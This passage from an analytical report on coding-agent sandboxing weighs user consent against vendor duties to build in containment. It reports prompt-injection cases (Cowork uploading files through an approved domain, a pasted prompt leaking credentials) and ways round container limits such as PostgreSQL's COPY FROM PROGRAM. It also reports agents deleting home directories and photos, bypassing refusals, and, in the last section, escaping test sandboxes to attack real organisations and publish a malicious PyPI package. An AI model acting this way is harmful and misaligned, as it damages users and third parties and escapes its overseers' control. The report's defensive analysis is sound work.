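### What development work needs

Scott Logic observes that agents are most useful when they can reach services beyond the local machine, such as source control and issue trackers, and often write to them. A developer who grants all this may give the agent back most of the access that the sandbox removed.

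Willison considers file access the easy part of sandboxing and network access the hard part. Installing a library requires a connection to a package registry, and each additional service needs another exception. NVIDIA wants every exception outside a fixed list to need approval each time, because an attacker can later exploit a remembered approval. The list therefore has to cover nearly all routine work to avoid approval fatigue, and someone has to keep it up to date.

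An agent can get around a container's limits through a service it is allowed to use. Alderson describes an agent in a well-restricted container with access to a staging database, which a team uses for trials before release. Teams often give the database account more rights than they intend. If the account has administrator rights in PostgreSQL, a common database system, the agent can run programs on the database server with the `COPY FROM PROGRAM` command. The container's network limits do not cover that server, so the agent could use it to download malicious code. The container works as designed, and the mistake is in the database account, which the developer may not have set up.

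Connections into the sandbox also cause trouble. A developer who wants to view the shop in a browser has to connect the browser to a web server inside the sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 8 of the 33 people who had used a sandbox for their agents reported difficulty with such connections or other networking. Another 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host.

Eight of the 33 also complained about having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch. SideKernel therefore has a command that saves the changes a user makes inside the sandbox for later sessions. But NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate passwords, old code and downloaded programs that an attacker could use, and recommends destroying and rebuilding them regularly. 12 Grams of Carbon's service addresses both problems by starting each session on a clean machine and running a script that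 installs everything the project needs. Someone has to write that script and fix it when the project changes.

### How many users isolate their agents

No vendor appears to have published data on how many of its users isolate their agents. The most direct evidence is Prasakis's survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were using an isolated environment, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Seven of the 35 considered their agent's built-in sandboxing sufficient, so the question seems to have measured isolation that users add themselves.

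The true share is probably lower than 38%. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal and expects real adoption to be significantly lower. The survey also guided the design of Prasakis's own sandbox, and most questions offered prepared answers.

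Of the 35 respondents who had never isolated an agent, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, 9 thought the benefit not worth the effort for their work, and only 4 had looked into isolation and found it too difficult. Respondents could choose several reasons. Easier tools would not be enough for this group, because most had not tried any. Of the 26 respondents who currently isolate agents, 12 used Docker Sandboxes and 9 used a full virtual machine. Nine of the 26 reported no significant difficulty, so the effort is manageable for some people, at least in a sample with this much technical skill.

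In a larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests there. That is reasonable if the boundary holds, but a developer who relaxes because the agent is "in a container", and forgets that the Docker socket is mounted, may approve a command that reaches the whole host.

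Permission settings are easier to count than sandboxes. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these files, 22.2% allowed the agent to run the file-deletion command `rm` without asking, and 21.3% allowed the same for `curl`, which can download files or send them out. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. The files do not record where the agents ran, so careful users may have written some of the permissive ones for agents in disposable virtual machines. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep these files out of shared projects.

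UpGuard also overstated one risk. It counted permission to run `find`, present in 29% of files, as dangerous because `find` can run other commands. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) at first made the same assumption in *Scanning the Harness*, but removed 62 findings after they found in Claude Code's documentation that a general permission for `find` does not cover its options for running commands or deleting files. Among 2,660 public agent set-ups, they found broad permission to run code in the settings of 2.5%. That figure is not directly comparable with UpGuard's, since many of the set-ups contained no permission settings.

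There is even less evidence on how well users build their boundaries. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) asked developers to confine one short program with seccomp, the Linux filter that Codex also uses. All but one produced a working solution, but the solutions were completely different. Every participant wanted to allow only what the program needed, but they disagreed about what that was. The program had no hidden behaviour, whereas a coding agent's needs are harder to predict because it may need different tools for each task. Configuring a container requires less specialised knowledge than writing a seccomp filter, so the result may exaggerate the difficulty for ordinary users. Still, it suggests that programming skill and a shared aim are not enough for people to choose the same boundary.

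### What an outer boundary adds and misses

A boundary around the whole agent keeps working when the vendor's controls fail. Cohen and Fogel describe a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, that researchers reported in January 2026. Cursor checked each command against a list of permitted ones, but an attacker could first change environment variables to turn a permitted command into an attack. A container would have limited the attack to what was inside it, even though Cursor's check would still have been flawed. It would also have limited attacks that used the flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented.

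One sandbox can also work for several agents. Of the 68 agent users in Prasakis's survey, 59 used Claude Code, 26 used Codex and 23 used GitHub Copilot, so many must have used more than one. Many of the tools that VirtusLab compares can run any command-line program, including agents such as Pi that have no permission system of their own. A user who changes agents can keep the same limits instead of learning another vendor's settings.

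Users who set up their own sandbox rely on its maker instead of the agent's vendor. VirtusLab recommends simple systems built from widely audited parts, because every added feature is more code to trust. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. A vendor's sandbox may have had more testing than a small project's, so replacing it with one does not necessarily improve security. Running one sandbox inside the other protects users against a flaw in either, provided that the inner one can start there.

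Isolation that users set up around an agent often leaves a poor record of what happened inside it. VirtusLab calls auditing the biggest gap in the tools it examined. Many record network traffic, but only one, Leash, had complete built-in logging of both file and network activity. Without such a record, users can't easily tell which restriction caused a task to fail, and they may switch off isolation to finish their work.

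A boundary also cannot determine which of the permitted actions the user intended. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a workspace containing several projects and asked it to change one of them, but the agent changed others as well. A container holding that workspace would have allowed every edit. The user could have prevented this by mounting only the one project, or by also mounting the others as read-only if the agent needed to consult them.

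Another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. The refusals would not have changed what a container around Codex allowed. To enforce a refusal through the container, the user would have to work out which files, credentials or connections the agent needed for the forbidden approach and remove them.

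## Whether approving an action makes the user responsible

A user who approves a command seems to accept responsibility for any damage it does, because the user saw the request before the command ran, understood it and was free to refuse. One participant in a Hacker News discussion of the wiped Mac, which the site frontpage reproduces, argued that Claude Code doesn't run `rm` until the user has approved it, so the deletion was "entirely the user's fault".

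Approval shifts responsibility in ordinary life. A homeowner who approves a builder's drawing cannot complain later that the wall is where the drawing showed it, but the homeowner has not agreed to the builder drilling through a gas pipe. When a user approves an agent's action, it likewise matters whether the approval was informed and free, and whether it covered the harm that followed. Whether approval changes anyone's legal liability is a separate question.

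### Whether the product asked

In the December 2025 case, the developer may not have approved the command at all. The original Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, doesn't mention an approval. Another participant in the frontpage thread quoted a later comment in which the developer mentioned using "yolo mode", probably the flag that skips permission prompts. If so, the developer never approved `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` specifically, but had agreed in advance to let commands run unread.

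That agreement is some reason to hold the user responsible. The flag has "dangerously" in its name, and the participant who found the comment wrote that people who use it are "literally telling us to let them shoot their foot". The same participant thought vendors should make sandboxes good enough that nobody feels the need for the flag. Someone who turns the prompts off has accepted a higher risk of mistakes and cannot complain about not being asked. But accepting a general risk is a weaker ground for blame than approving the deletion itself.

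Many users approve actions in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point skipped all prompts or chosen not to be prompted again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Many chose rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program and so do almost anything the user can.

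Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary of the company's research, puts the share of sessions that new users fully auto-approve at roughly 20%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole run, which is not clearly a worse way to supervise. Some may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes the researchers' caveat that part of the change may come from users adjusting a product that asked about everything by default. Anthropic's engineers concede that watching the run requires a user who is technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes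 off track.

The case is simpler for the flaws that let a project's hook run before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who downloaded a repository only to review a stranger's proposed change had chosen to open the folder, but had not agreed to run anything in it. Even if approval would make the user responsible, the vendor cannot rely on it here, because the hook ran before the user was asked.

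### Whether the user understood

A command's text often doesn't reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and compile a program again. What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The user would see the same approval prompt in both of the paper's example projects, but in one the command deletes only the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

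*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The study started from reports of trouble, so it cannot show how often ordinary prompts mislead users.

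Mike Wolak's case, from October 2025, fits the consent argument better than the December one because his permission prompts were on. By Docker's account, Claude Code's permission system failed to detect that the command would expand into a destructive one before he approved it, so the prompt did not show everything the command would do. In another report that Docker cites, Claude Code had created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, which the shell interpreted as a command to delete the home directory. A user who knew about the stray folder could have approved that command in good faith.

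Users can examine a command before approving it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a key combination that makes Claude Code explain a proposed shell command and its risk without running it. It also suggests checking which files the command touches and whether the user could reverse it. The December command would have failed that check because it included the home directory. Walker, a developer who blogged about the case, thought the first half of the command looked fine at a glance but found the danger fairly obvious on a careful reading. A developer who approved that command without reading it would bear a good part of the blame.

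The same can't be said of an office worker. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that technical users can judge a command from its raw text, but others typically can't. Anthropic's engineers drew the same conclusion when they designed Cowork.

The vendor also decides how much information an approval prompt gives the user. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a container without network access, records what happens and then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. When harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was Claude Code's automatic approval, which Wu and colleagues ran with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions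 of the same tasks. The test shows that a product can check what a command does before anyone is held responsible for it. Because a language model made Caper's decisions, the test doesn't show that people would choose better with the same information.

Anthropic's February 2026 exercise tests understanding in another way, because the employee pasted in the instruction requesting the action rather than only approving it. A colleague's email had asked, in effect, "can you run this for me?", and the step that sent out the cloud credentials was readable in the pasted text. The prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how often the agent complied. The exercise doesn't show how many employees would fall for the email, since the researcher tricked only one.

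The employee was arguably careless to run a long prompt without reading it. But the researcher had disguised what the prompt would do, and a person who is deceived into agreeing is less responsible than one who agrees knowing the facts. In a real attack, the attacker would bear most of the blame. Anthropic's engineers write that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, which also makes it hard to say that the agent malfunctioned.

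### Whether the user could refuse

A user can easily refuse a single prompt and add a comment proposing a safer alternative, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* says is often the fastest way forward. Reading every prompt carefully enough to know which to refuse is harder. One participant in the frontpage thread complained of having to approve something every 3 to 15 seconds. Another approved every command and still found the agent much faster than working by hand.

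Anthropic (2026), in comments to the US standards agency NIST, wrote that if every action needs approval, "much of the efficiency benefit disappears". A vendor that markets its agent as fast therefore has reason to expect that users will not check everything. But a developer working alone is not forced to skip checks, because they can slow down, use a sandbox or do the task without an agent, so this part of the consent argument mostly holds.

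### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that users approve 97% of prompts, compared with its earlier figure of 93%. It takes this high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether a user was careful; somebody also has to know which commands were dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 5 of them are overeager. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 5 and approve the other 995, a rate of 99.5%. A reviewer who approves 930 might have refused all 5 or none of them.

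Anthropic paid for an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Around five in six testers missed the command even before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so the experiment may well understate how carefully people guard their own files.

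In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for Cursor, Gomes and McPeak say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor and Anthropic both offer an automated reviewer to remedy this, so they have an interest in the finding. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) supports it with evidence from a related task, reviewing finished code that agents submit to a project. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, which makes a general drift towards leniency less likely. Growing and partly justified trust in the agents could still explain some of the change.

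If these results carry over to ordinary users, the person who missed a dangerous prompt did what most people would do. That doesn't excuse someone who never looked, but it weakens the claim that the vendor met its own responsibility by asking for approval. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites Ben Green, who in 2022 examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argued that such oversight can shift the blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

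### When a classifier gives the answer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides on many of the actions that would otherwise require the user's approval. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different one. The permission prompts described earlier now appear mainly to people who keep manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

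Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

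In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 commands above. The fractions are averages over many such batches.

| Who decides | Overeager commands let through, of 5 | Harmless commands blocked, of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| A user who approves 93% without discriminating | 4.65 | About 70 |
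| A user who reads everything and makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Auto mode's classifier | 0.85 | About 4 |

The figure of five overeager commands is invented for the example. The first row assumes that the user refuses commands at random, and the last assumes that every command reaches the classifier and that Anthropic's rates apply to this user's work. The 17% is based on only 52 real examples from the company's staff, so a few different results would change it noticeably. A user would have to catch more than 83% of the overeager commands to do better than the classifier. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully.

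In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. People chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may explain some of the gap.

Better protection makes the consent argument harder to apply, because the user was never asked to approve a harmful command that the classifier lets through. The user chose the product and the task, but may have simply left auto mode on. Anthropic wrote the classifier's basic instructions and decided what it blocks by default, so Anthropic is much more responsible than the user for the mistaken approval. The user bears more responsibility if they deliberately loosened those rules or ignored the company's advice to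 personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode might not have helped in the February exercise either, because an instruction in the user's input looks like consent even if someone else wrote it. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access such defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they put the instruction for the action in the user's input.

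### How far a yes extends

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. When one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to a project, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the user had consented to that much damage. People make the same mistake when they blame the user for every result of an approved task.

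Docker reports that the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, which he recovered because iCloud still had copies. His approval did not cover the photos. Some of them were presumably his wife's as much as his, so even if he had approved their deletion, he could not have given away her interest in them.

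Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only that person's emails from last month, and the agent deletes every email in either group. The agent stayed within its permissions and followed the request as it understood it, but Anthropic told NIST that this is among the paths "the user never intended to authorize". The user is partly responsible because the request was ambiguous, but giving the agent permission to delete email does not add to that responsibility.

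Experts also approve more than they realise. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to work. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and that the agent would then upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the uploads through because they went to an approved address. Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything anyone can do through it. They had missed this in a filter they designed, so a user who is asked about a domain in the middle of a task can hardly be expected to do better.

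### Consent and what counts as a vulnerability

Security teams often use consent to decide whether a report describes a flaw in the product or a product that did what the user allowed. Anthropic accepted the startup cases as vulnerabilities because the user had not yet agreed to anything. By that reasoning, a hook that runs after the user accepts the folder would seem to be the feature working as intended.

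Some line of this sort is needed because coding tools exist to run code, including other people's code, and no vendor could ship one if every harmful result counted as a flaw. But "Do you trust this folder?" is a broad question. A developer who wants to inspect a stranger's change may say yes to see the files, without meaning to let the stranger's commands run.

A user's consent does not always settle who is responsible. Docker says Anthropic labelled Wolak's report as a bug and a security matter, even though his permission prompts were on. Anthropic also fixed the Cowork leak, although the data had left by an approved route.

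Other disputes are harder to assess. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* relays two of them from the trade press. In one, Salesforce disputed researchers' findings, called them specific to a configuration and pointed to human oversight of the agent. In the other, researchers reported structural problems in the Model Context Protocol, and Anthropic, which created it, initially responded that secure implementation was up to developers. PointGuard AI, which sells monitoring for AI systems, calls such replies "responsibility deflection".

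Salesforce's point about configuration is fair if the customer knowingly chose a risky one, but much less fair if the product came that way. PointGuard AI doesn't say which it was. The appeal to human oversight is weaker, because a person who can refuse an action may not notice that they should. The dispute over MCP is about a different kind of choice, made by the developers who build on the protocol. The users who later approve an agent's actions are different people, and may know nothing about how the developers implemented it.

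A vendor may also be right that a report does not describe a vulnerability and still need to change the product. The label mostly determines whether the security team issues an urgent fix. An uninformative approval prompt might not qualify as a vulnerability, but only the vendor can rewrite it.

### What prompts are good for

Prompts are still useful because they tell the user what the agent is about to do, and the user, who knows the files, may notice a danger that a classifier cannot. Some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test set came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, though auto mode caught 800 that people approved.

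Prompts also keep a person in charge of important decisions. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The consent argument is strongest in these cases, because the user has deliberately chosen a particular action.

People may pay more attention when asked to approve a plan than when asked to approve each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company told NIST that people should set the direction, review the results and intervene when something goes wrong. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so people without technical training can judge it too.

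The 39% figure should be interpreted as carefully as the 93% figure. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the design or have changed their minds, and Anthropic has not published a test of how many dangerous plans they catch. A harmless plan can also be carried out with a harmful command. In December 2025, a user would have been right to approve a plan to delete three old project folders. The plan would have made clear that the user had not agreed to delete the home directory, but it would not have stopped the command.

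## The argument that vendors must build containment in

The case for a vendor's duty starts before the user types anything, with what the vendor knew about its agent and what it could have built. It has five premises:

1. Serious harm from an uncontained agent is foreseeable.
2. The vendor knows best how its agent fails.
3. The vendor can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost.
4. Most people keep the settings a product ships with.
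5. Some of the people harmed never chose to run an agent.

On this argument, the vendor must ship the agent with working containment. Facts alone do not create a duty, so the argument also needs a moral principle: whoever can foresee a serious harm and most easily prevent it should prevent it, unless the people at risk have freely accepted the risk. People who never chose to run an agent cannot have accepted the risk, so the exception does not cover them.

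### Foreseeable harm

Vendors have acknowledged in writing that hostile input can defeat their models. In a letter to NIST in March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" of language models. Anthropic told NIST on the same day that no model will ever withstand every hostile input, and that a security design which depends on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. Accidental deletions were just as foreseeable for any vendor that released a similar agent after those of October and December 2025.

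Vendors can object that they foresee trouble only in general terms, but a sandbox requires no more than that. Anthropic says in its letter that its list of attacks came from its own research and testing, not from incidents it had observed, and its engineers expect better models to find routes that nobody thought to block. This would be a good defence if the remedy were a list of forbidden commands, because nobody can forbid a command they haven't imagined. A sandbox that blocks access to a folder does so for every command, so the vendor only has to foresee that some command will eventually go wrong.

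Users can also foresee harm, at least when they type a flag with "dangerously" in its name. Anyone who can foresee harm has a reason to prevent it, so the argument needs its other premises to show why the duty falls on the vendor in particular.

### What the vendor knows and what it doesn't

A vendor can learn about far more agent failures than a single developer, who may see an agent delete the wrong folder once. The vendor receives bug and security reports from all its customers and can study usage data that no customer has. It also wrote the harness. Anthropic told NIST that the harness and the execution environment, more than the model, determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. Few users could discover for themselves that hooks run outside Claude Code's sandbox, or that a failed command may run again outside the sandbox.

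The same letter contains a good objection. Whether an agent's solution is resourceful or unwanted often depends on "context the agent cannot see", and the vendor cannot see that context either. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The calendar workaround might be welcome at one company and treated as a breach at another. A general-purpose sandbox would stop neither agent, because each used only the access it had.

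The objection limits what the vendor must decide, but still leaves it plenty to do. Agents fail in much the same ways for every customer, and customers all keep things they value in their home directories. A vendor can build a default on that general knowledge. The user then adds local knowledge by choosing a folder, and the deployer adds it by deciding whose calendars and documents the agent may open. NVIDIA's security team divides responsibility in a similar way, calling operating-system limits on files and network access mandatory for coding agents but treating inaccurate output as the user's responsibility.

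### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place losses on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the least expense. That party will then take the precautions that save more than they cost and skip the rest. If a factory can fit a guard to a saw for $5, and each buyer would have to spend $50 to make one, the factory is the cheapest cost avoider, even if every accident involves a careless buyer.

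Calabresi was asking who should be liable for losses. His reasoning can also support a duty to take the precaution, because society wastes effort when the job falls to the party that finds it harder.

Suppose an agent has a million users and each would need two hours to set up isolation, for a total of 2,000,000 hours. If the vendor instead had twenty engineers spend a year building it in, at 2,000 hours each, the work would take 40,000 hours, or 2% as much time.

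Twenty engineers may be too few. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Their work covered the whole company, so their number isn't an estimate of how many engineers one product's sandbox would need. But even 150 engineers working for a full year would spend 300,000 hours, or 15% of the users' total.

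The number of users matters more. At two hours each, 20,000 users would spend 40,000 hours, the same as the twenty engineers, so a small project with fewer users would not be the cheapest cost avoider if it built a sandbox from scratch. But it could use Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, and operating systems already supply much of what a sandbox needs.

The sum also leaves out several things, including maintenance, which is needed because new tools and system updates can break a sandbox. If the twenty engineers stayed on, the vendor would spend another 40,000 hours every year. But a million users would have to maintain their own set-ups too, so counting maintenance probably strengthens the case for having the vendor do the work.

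False blocks, in which the sandbox stops harmless work, could reverse the result. The vendor's route saves 1,960,000 hours, or just under two hours per user, which is about 2 minutes and 20 seconds a week over fifty working weeks. If the vendor's sandbox wasted that much more of the average user's time each week than a home-made one, the saving would be gone within a year. Someone who uses Docker every day could easily lose more than that, because Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox.

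Users with unusual needs also lose time to built-in limits. If 5% of a million users each spent ten hours working around a limit that didn't suit them, they would spend 500,000 hours in total. If the vendor had made workarounds impossible, those users would have to give up the work or switch products. Saving users' time is therefore a much better argument for a default that people can change than for one they can't.

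The simple sum also overlooks that most users would never spend the two hours. Even at the 38% rate of isolation in Prasakis's survey, 380,000 of the million users would spend 760,000 hours, and the other 620,000 would have no isolation. The vendor's work would therefore save fewer hours than the sum suggests, but it would also protect those 620,000 people. Calabresi's total includes the accidents they would otherwise suffer, and nobody seems to have published an accident rate from which to estimate them.

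In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff reframed the test as who is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. When the user is a developer working alone, that is usually the vendor. A bank with its own security staff may be better placed than any vendor to make that comparison for its databases. The Frontier Model Forum's letter treats unsafe configuration as a separate source of risk, such as when someone deploys an agent without strong authentication or extends it beyond its intended boundaries. A vendor can make such mistakes less likely, but the deployer can usually prevent them more cheaply.

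### Secure by design and secure by default

Governments already make much the same argument about ordinary software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. In the October 2023 version, the agencies argue that responsibility belongs "upstream, with the manufacturers", where it is most likely to prevent attacks. Millions of customers cannot each become security experts, and small organisations lack the money and time to try, but work by a relatively small number of manufacturers protects everyone who uses their products.

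A product is secure by design if its maker planned for likely attacks before development began and built in reasonable protection. It is secure by default if it resists common attacks from the first use, without extra steps or charges. CISA compares such protections to seat belts, which carmakers fit to every new car. A secure product also warns customers that leaving the safe settings is risky.

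CISA is especially critical of hardening guides, the instructions that customers must follow to make an unsafe product safer. Many customers never find them, and others misapply them. CISA wants makers to ship the safe configuration and write a "loosening guide", which explains in plain language which settings a customer may relax and the risks of doing so.

CISA says that its principles apply to AI systems, although some practices may need changes. The principles would require a coding agent to start with its sandbox on, at no extra cost. If the sandbox could not start, the agent should at least warn the user prominently and repeatedly. Users should not have to find and list their own credential files. The vendor should also observe how people use the sandbox in real work and report the results.

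By that standard, much of Anthropic's advice on Claude Code's sandbox is a hardening guide, because users have to turn the sandbox on and then close its gaps. Codex comes closer to meeting the standard, because its sandbox is on by default and users consult the documentation to loosen it.

CISA also recommends that after an attack on a customer who had left a protection off, the maker should say whether that protection would have helped and consider turning it on for everyone, instead of pointing out that it was off. The same question applies to the wiped Mac, although no attacker was involved. Anthropic had announced its sandbox two months earlier, and with it on, the first attempt to delete the home directory would have failed.

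The guidance supports a vendor's duty only up to a point. Its definitions concern malicious attackers, so they fit prompt injection better than a model's own mistakes. It describes itself as information, not regulation. It also leaves the final trade-off between security and other needs to the customer's senior executives, which suggests a safe default that the customer may loosen. A developer working alone has to make that decision personally.

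### Whether people keep the default

The vendor's choice of default matters because users often leave it unchanged. CISA reports that organisations commonly keep insecure settings because they don't know a hardening guide exists, and that many administrators have never added a second login check to their own accounts. CISA gives no percentages, and its examples come from company networks.

The evidence on coding agents is indirect but more relevant. In Prasakis's survey, most people who had never isolated an agent had not considered doing so. UpGuard's Claude Code settings files come from people who did change something, and far more of the files allowed `rm` without asking than forbade any action. The sample is unusual, but it suggests that vendors who ship weak limits can't expect users to strengthen them.

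According to Anthropic's figures, most Claude Code users have at some point turned off some or all of its prompts, so people evidently change a default that keeps interrupting them. They might leave a sandbox on longer if it rarely interrupts them, but a developer might turn it off the same day if it keeps blocking access to a database.

Codex and Claude Code do similar work, but Codex runs in a sandbox by default and Claude Code does not. If OpenAI published how many users remove the sandbox, and Anthropic how many turn it on, outsiders could estimate how much the default matters. Differences between the two groups of users would make the estimate less reliable, but it would still be better evidence than any now available.

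A product has to start in some state, and people's inertia favours a loose default as much as a strict one. This answers critics who might say that a strict default exploits inertia to impose limits people never chose. An overly strict sandbox is also easier to notice and fix, because the developer gets an error message and can give the agent access to another folder, whereas a developer with no sandbox may not notice a problem until files are gone.

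### Users who cannot judge the risk

Anthropic's engineers say they match "isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". By Anthropic's account, a vendor can create too much friction for experts or place too much trust in people who can't judge what the agent is doing. That is why Cowork, the product for office workers, has the stronger sandbox.

On this argument, people without technical training need more than a stronger sandbox. A prompt that displays a shell command gives them no real choice, so the product should ask questions they can answer, such as which folder to open or whether the agent may delete anything in it. Vendors also cannot expect them to read documentation about proxies and kernels. Anthropic's engineers write that "admins" should set the absolute boundary, but someone using an agent at home usually has no admin, so that job falls to the vendor.

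A vendor can't be sure who is using its agent. Anthropic told NIST that its own designers now ship code, its lawyers write evaluation scripts and its policy researchers build data pipelines. Agents make this possible, and Anthropic presents it as a benefit. But these people may not be able to check an agent's commands as a developer could. Anthropic originally designed Claude Code on the assumption that the average user can read those commands, and that assumption becomes less safe as more non-developers adopt the product.

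A vendor could ask new users how experienced they are, but people may overrate themselves. It seems better to choose a default that suits less expert users and let experts relax it. Experts would lose a few minutes changing the setting, but with a looser default a beginner could lose everything in the home directory.

### People who never ran an agent

A user who runs an agent gets some benefit in return for the risk, but the agent can also reach the systems of other people, who may get no benefit and won't be asked for permission. In 2026, agents being tested at AI companies broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

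On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The models then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company later reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations.

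Anthropic's models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research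 model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also acknowledged that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened. A month later it admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the environment.

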